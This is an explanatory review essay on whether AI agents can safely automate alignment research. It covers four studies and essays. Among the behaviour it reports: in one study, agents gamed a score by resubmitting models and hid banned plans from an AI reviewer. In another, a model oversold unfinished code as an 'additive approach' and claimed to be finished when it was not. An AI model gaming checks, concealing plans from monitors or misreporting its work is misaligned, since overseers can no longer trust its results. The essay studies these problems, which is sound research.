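In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that handing safety research to AI agents could make its mistakes harder to catch. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps show whether the next one is safe. The plan ends with an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument doesn't assume that the agents are sabotaging anything.

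They blame hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Few people could define a bus precisely, but nearly everyone can tell whether there is one in a photo. Judging a model's safety is much harder. Researchers can't let a dangerous model do serious harm to see what happens, so they run honesty tests or look for warning signs inside the model, then judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour after release. If people tend to get this wrong in the same direction, asking more of them won't help, and training agents on their approval will teach the agents the same mistake.

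Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why reviewers may catch fewer of the agents' mistakes:

- **Training for approval:** It removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model being tested what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do that.
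- **Arguments people can't follow:** Safety arguments for very capable AI may depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.
- **Shared mistakes:** Agents with the same weights and training data may all go wrong in the same way.

They add that agents can produce research much faster than people can, which may push reviewers to hurry. The point about approval has the most experimental support. In the rubric experiments, for instance, the weak verifier gave credit by mistake more often as training went on. The point about arguments nobody can follow is a prediction about future systems.

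Even if every piece of research is sound, the overall verdict can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. If the papers' uncertainties are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a one in five chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, the chance of scheming is about 10%.

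A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to track. But the verdict would then depend on the agent's judgment of which papers matter, which is just as hard to check.

Researchers in other sciences correct such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments and better theories eventually changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on having that time, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

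### Starting with what experiments can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful because he thinks people can check much of this research well. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. Some work has a score that either goes up or doesn't. In "normal science", researchers test ideas with experiments or check proofs, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, researchers can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

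Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. Experiments are also unusually easy to run, since researchers can look inside a model and test it at computer speed. AI agents could therefore take over this work first. Developers could then have them do a huge amount of it, partly to find out how far to trust AI with conceptual research.

He suggests several experiments along these lines:

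- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know the subject can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then see whether people who missed them at first can find them with AI help.
- Train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and see how well it handles difficulty 2, as evidence of how it would do at difficulty 3, which nobody can mark.

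Carlsmith also notes that some ideas researchers could once only argue about, such as AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals, have become testable as models have improved. This supports the reply to Wentworth, since researchers may later be able to work on problems that they can't work on now.

He wants only an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that building one won't take major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the case for trusting even that AI is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The same step goes wrong in the example of the ten papers.

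Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that agents can do much of the checkable work, and that the final verdict will need judgment. They disagree about whether an agent's record on work people can check is good enough evidence about its work on questions people can't check. Carlsmith thinks it can be, provided the agents aren't deliberately manipulating the tests. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task nobody can mark. A developer would have to predict this from an understanding of how models generalise, which researchers don't yet have, or find a better way to judge the task itself.

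The usual proposal for judging the task better is to break it into smaller questions. One view is that some of these questions will still need difficult judgment, and that existing methods don't show how to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues want to test methods on tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't, and on finished research that a model hasn't seen. Good results would make Carlsmith's plan more credible, but applying them to questions that nobody can mark would still be an extrapolation.

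In the meantime, alignment could fall behind. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that companies can ultimately judge work on making AI more capable by measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only through human judgment, which may be faulty. Carlsmith partly agrees. A company can try again after a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after a serious flaw in a safety case.

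### Ten failures with a score

An Anthropic study provides evidence for the first step of Carlsmith's plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting flaws in a score instead of doing what the user wanted.

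For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks and dropped to zero if any one didn't improve. The researchers prompted the agents to raise this score but didn't train them on it.

Chen and colleagues hid one test for each failure from the agents to find out whether they had fixed the failure or only raised the score. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. Selected leading methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In separate audits, another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

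Some hidden tests were much closer to the visible ones than others. According to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study, the hidden test for giving in to users came from a different dataset, in which the user keeps pushing back. The hidden test for power-seeking used new games from the same benchmark as the visible test.

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't carry over to new tests. The streetlight argument predicts this for a narrow measure, and the result suggests that several different measures can help a lot, though someone has to build them first. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people had already studied and could measure, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new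 or rare to have a benchmark.

Another result shows how a loose check can miss damage. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. All ten winning methods passed, but each lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check used so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It would also have missed any loss in untested abilities, such as giving sound advice.

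The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures the humans worked on, the agents' best method did better than the best human one, and it took the agents 6.4 hours on average to get there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

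The agents tended to converge on the same approach, which bears on the worries of Bowkis and colleagues. When the problem was a model giving in to users, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own better answers. The agents may not have converged only because they were copies of one model, since they also shared a survey of earlier research and could see each other's results. The convergence did no obvious harm here, because the benchmarks showed whether the approach worked. In research without such tests, agreement among the agents would be weak evidence that they were right.

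A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a winning method, but the count includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

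Agents may behave differently when nobody can easily score their work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reports his own observations of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, not an experiment. Newer models have since replaced both. He gave them unusually hard tasks and often let them work unsupervised for long periods, which he thinks made problems more common.

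Greenblatt found that the models often claimed to have finished when they hadn't. They were most likely to skip tricky parts where it wasn't obvious whether they had done the work. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

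This is close to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The tests did pass, and the model had added code, but a busy reader would have concluded that the job was finished. Greenblatt says the models often barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks, which are hard to check with a program.

He had some success using a second AI as a reviewer, but reviewers were often swayed by the first model's write-up and sometimes missed cheating even when he had told them what to look for. He estimates that instructions and checks designed for each problem solved about 80% of one aspect of the overselling and 50% of another.

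Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded models for skipping parts of tasks where they might visibly fail. If so, training would have caused the streetlight effect, but he has no access to the training and calls his explanation a guess. He also can't always tell whether a model isn't trying or lacks the ability.

He thinks the overselling currently harms safety research only modestly more than it harms research on making AI more capable, but he expects the gap to grow as companies fix the faults that matter most to customers. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like the ones he was setting. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. He wants safety researchers to concentrate on those tasks, because companies will probably fix the more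 visible problems in software engineering anyway.
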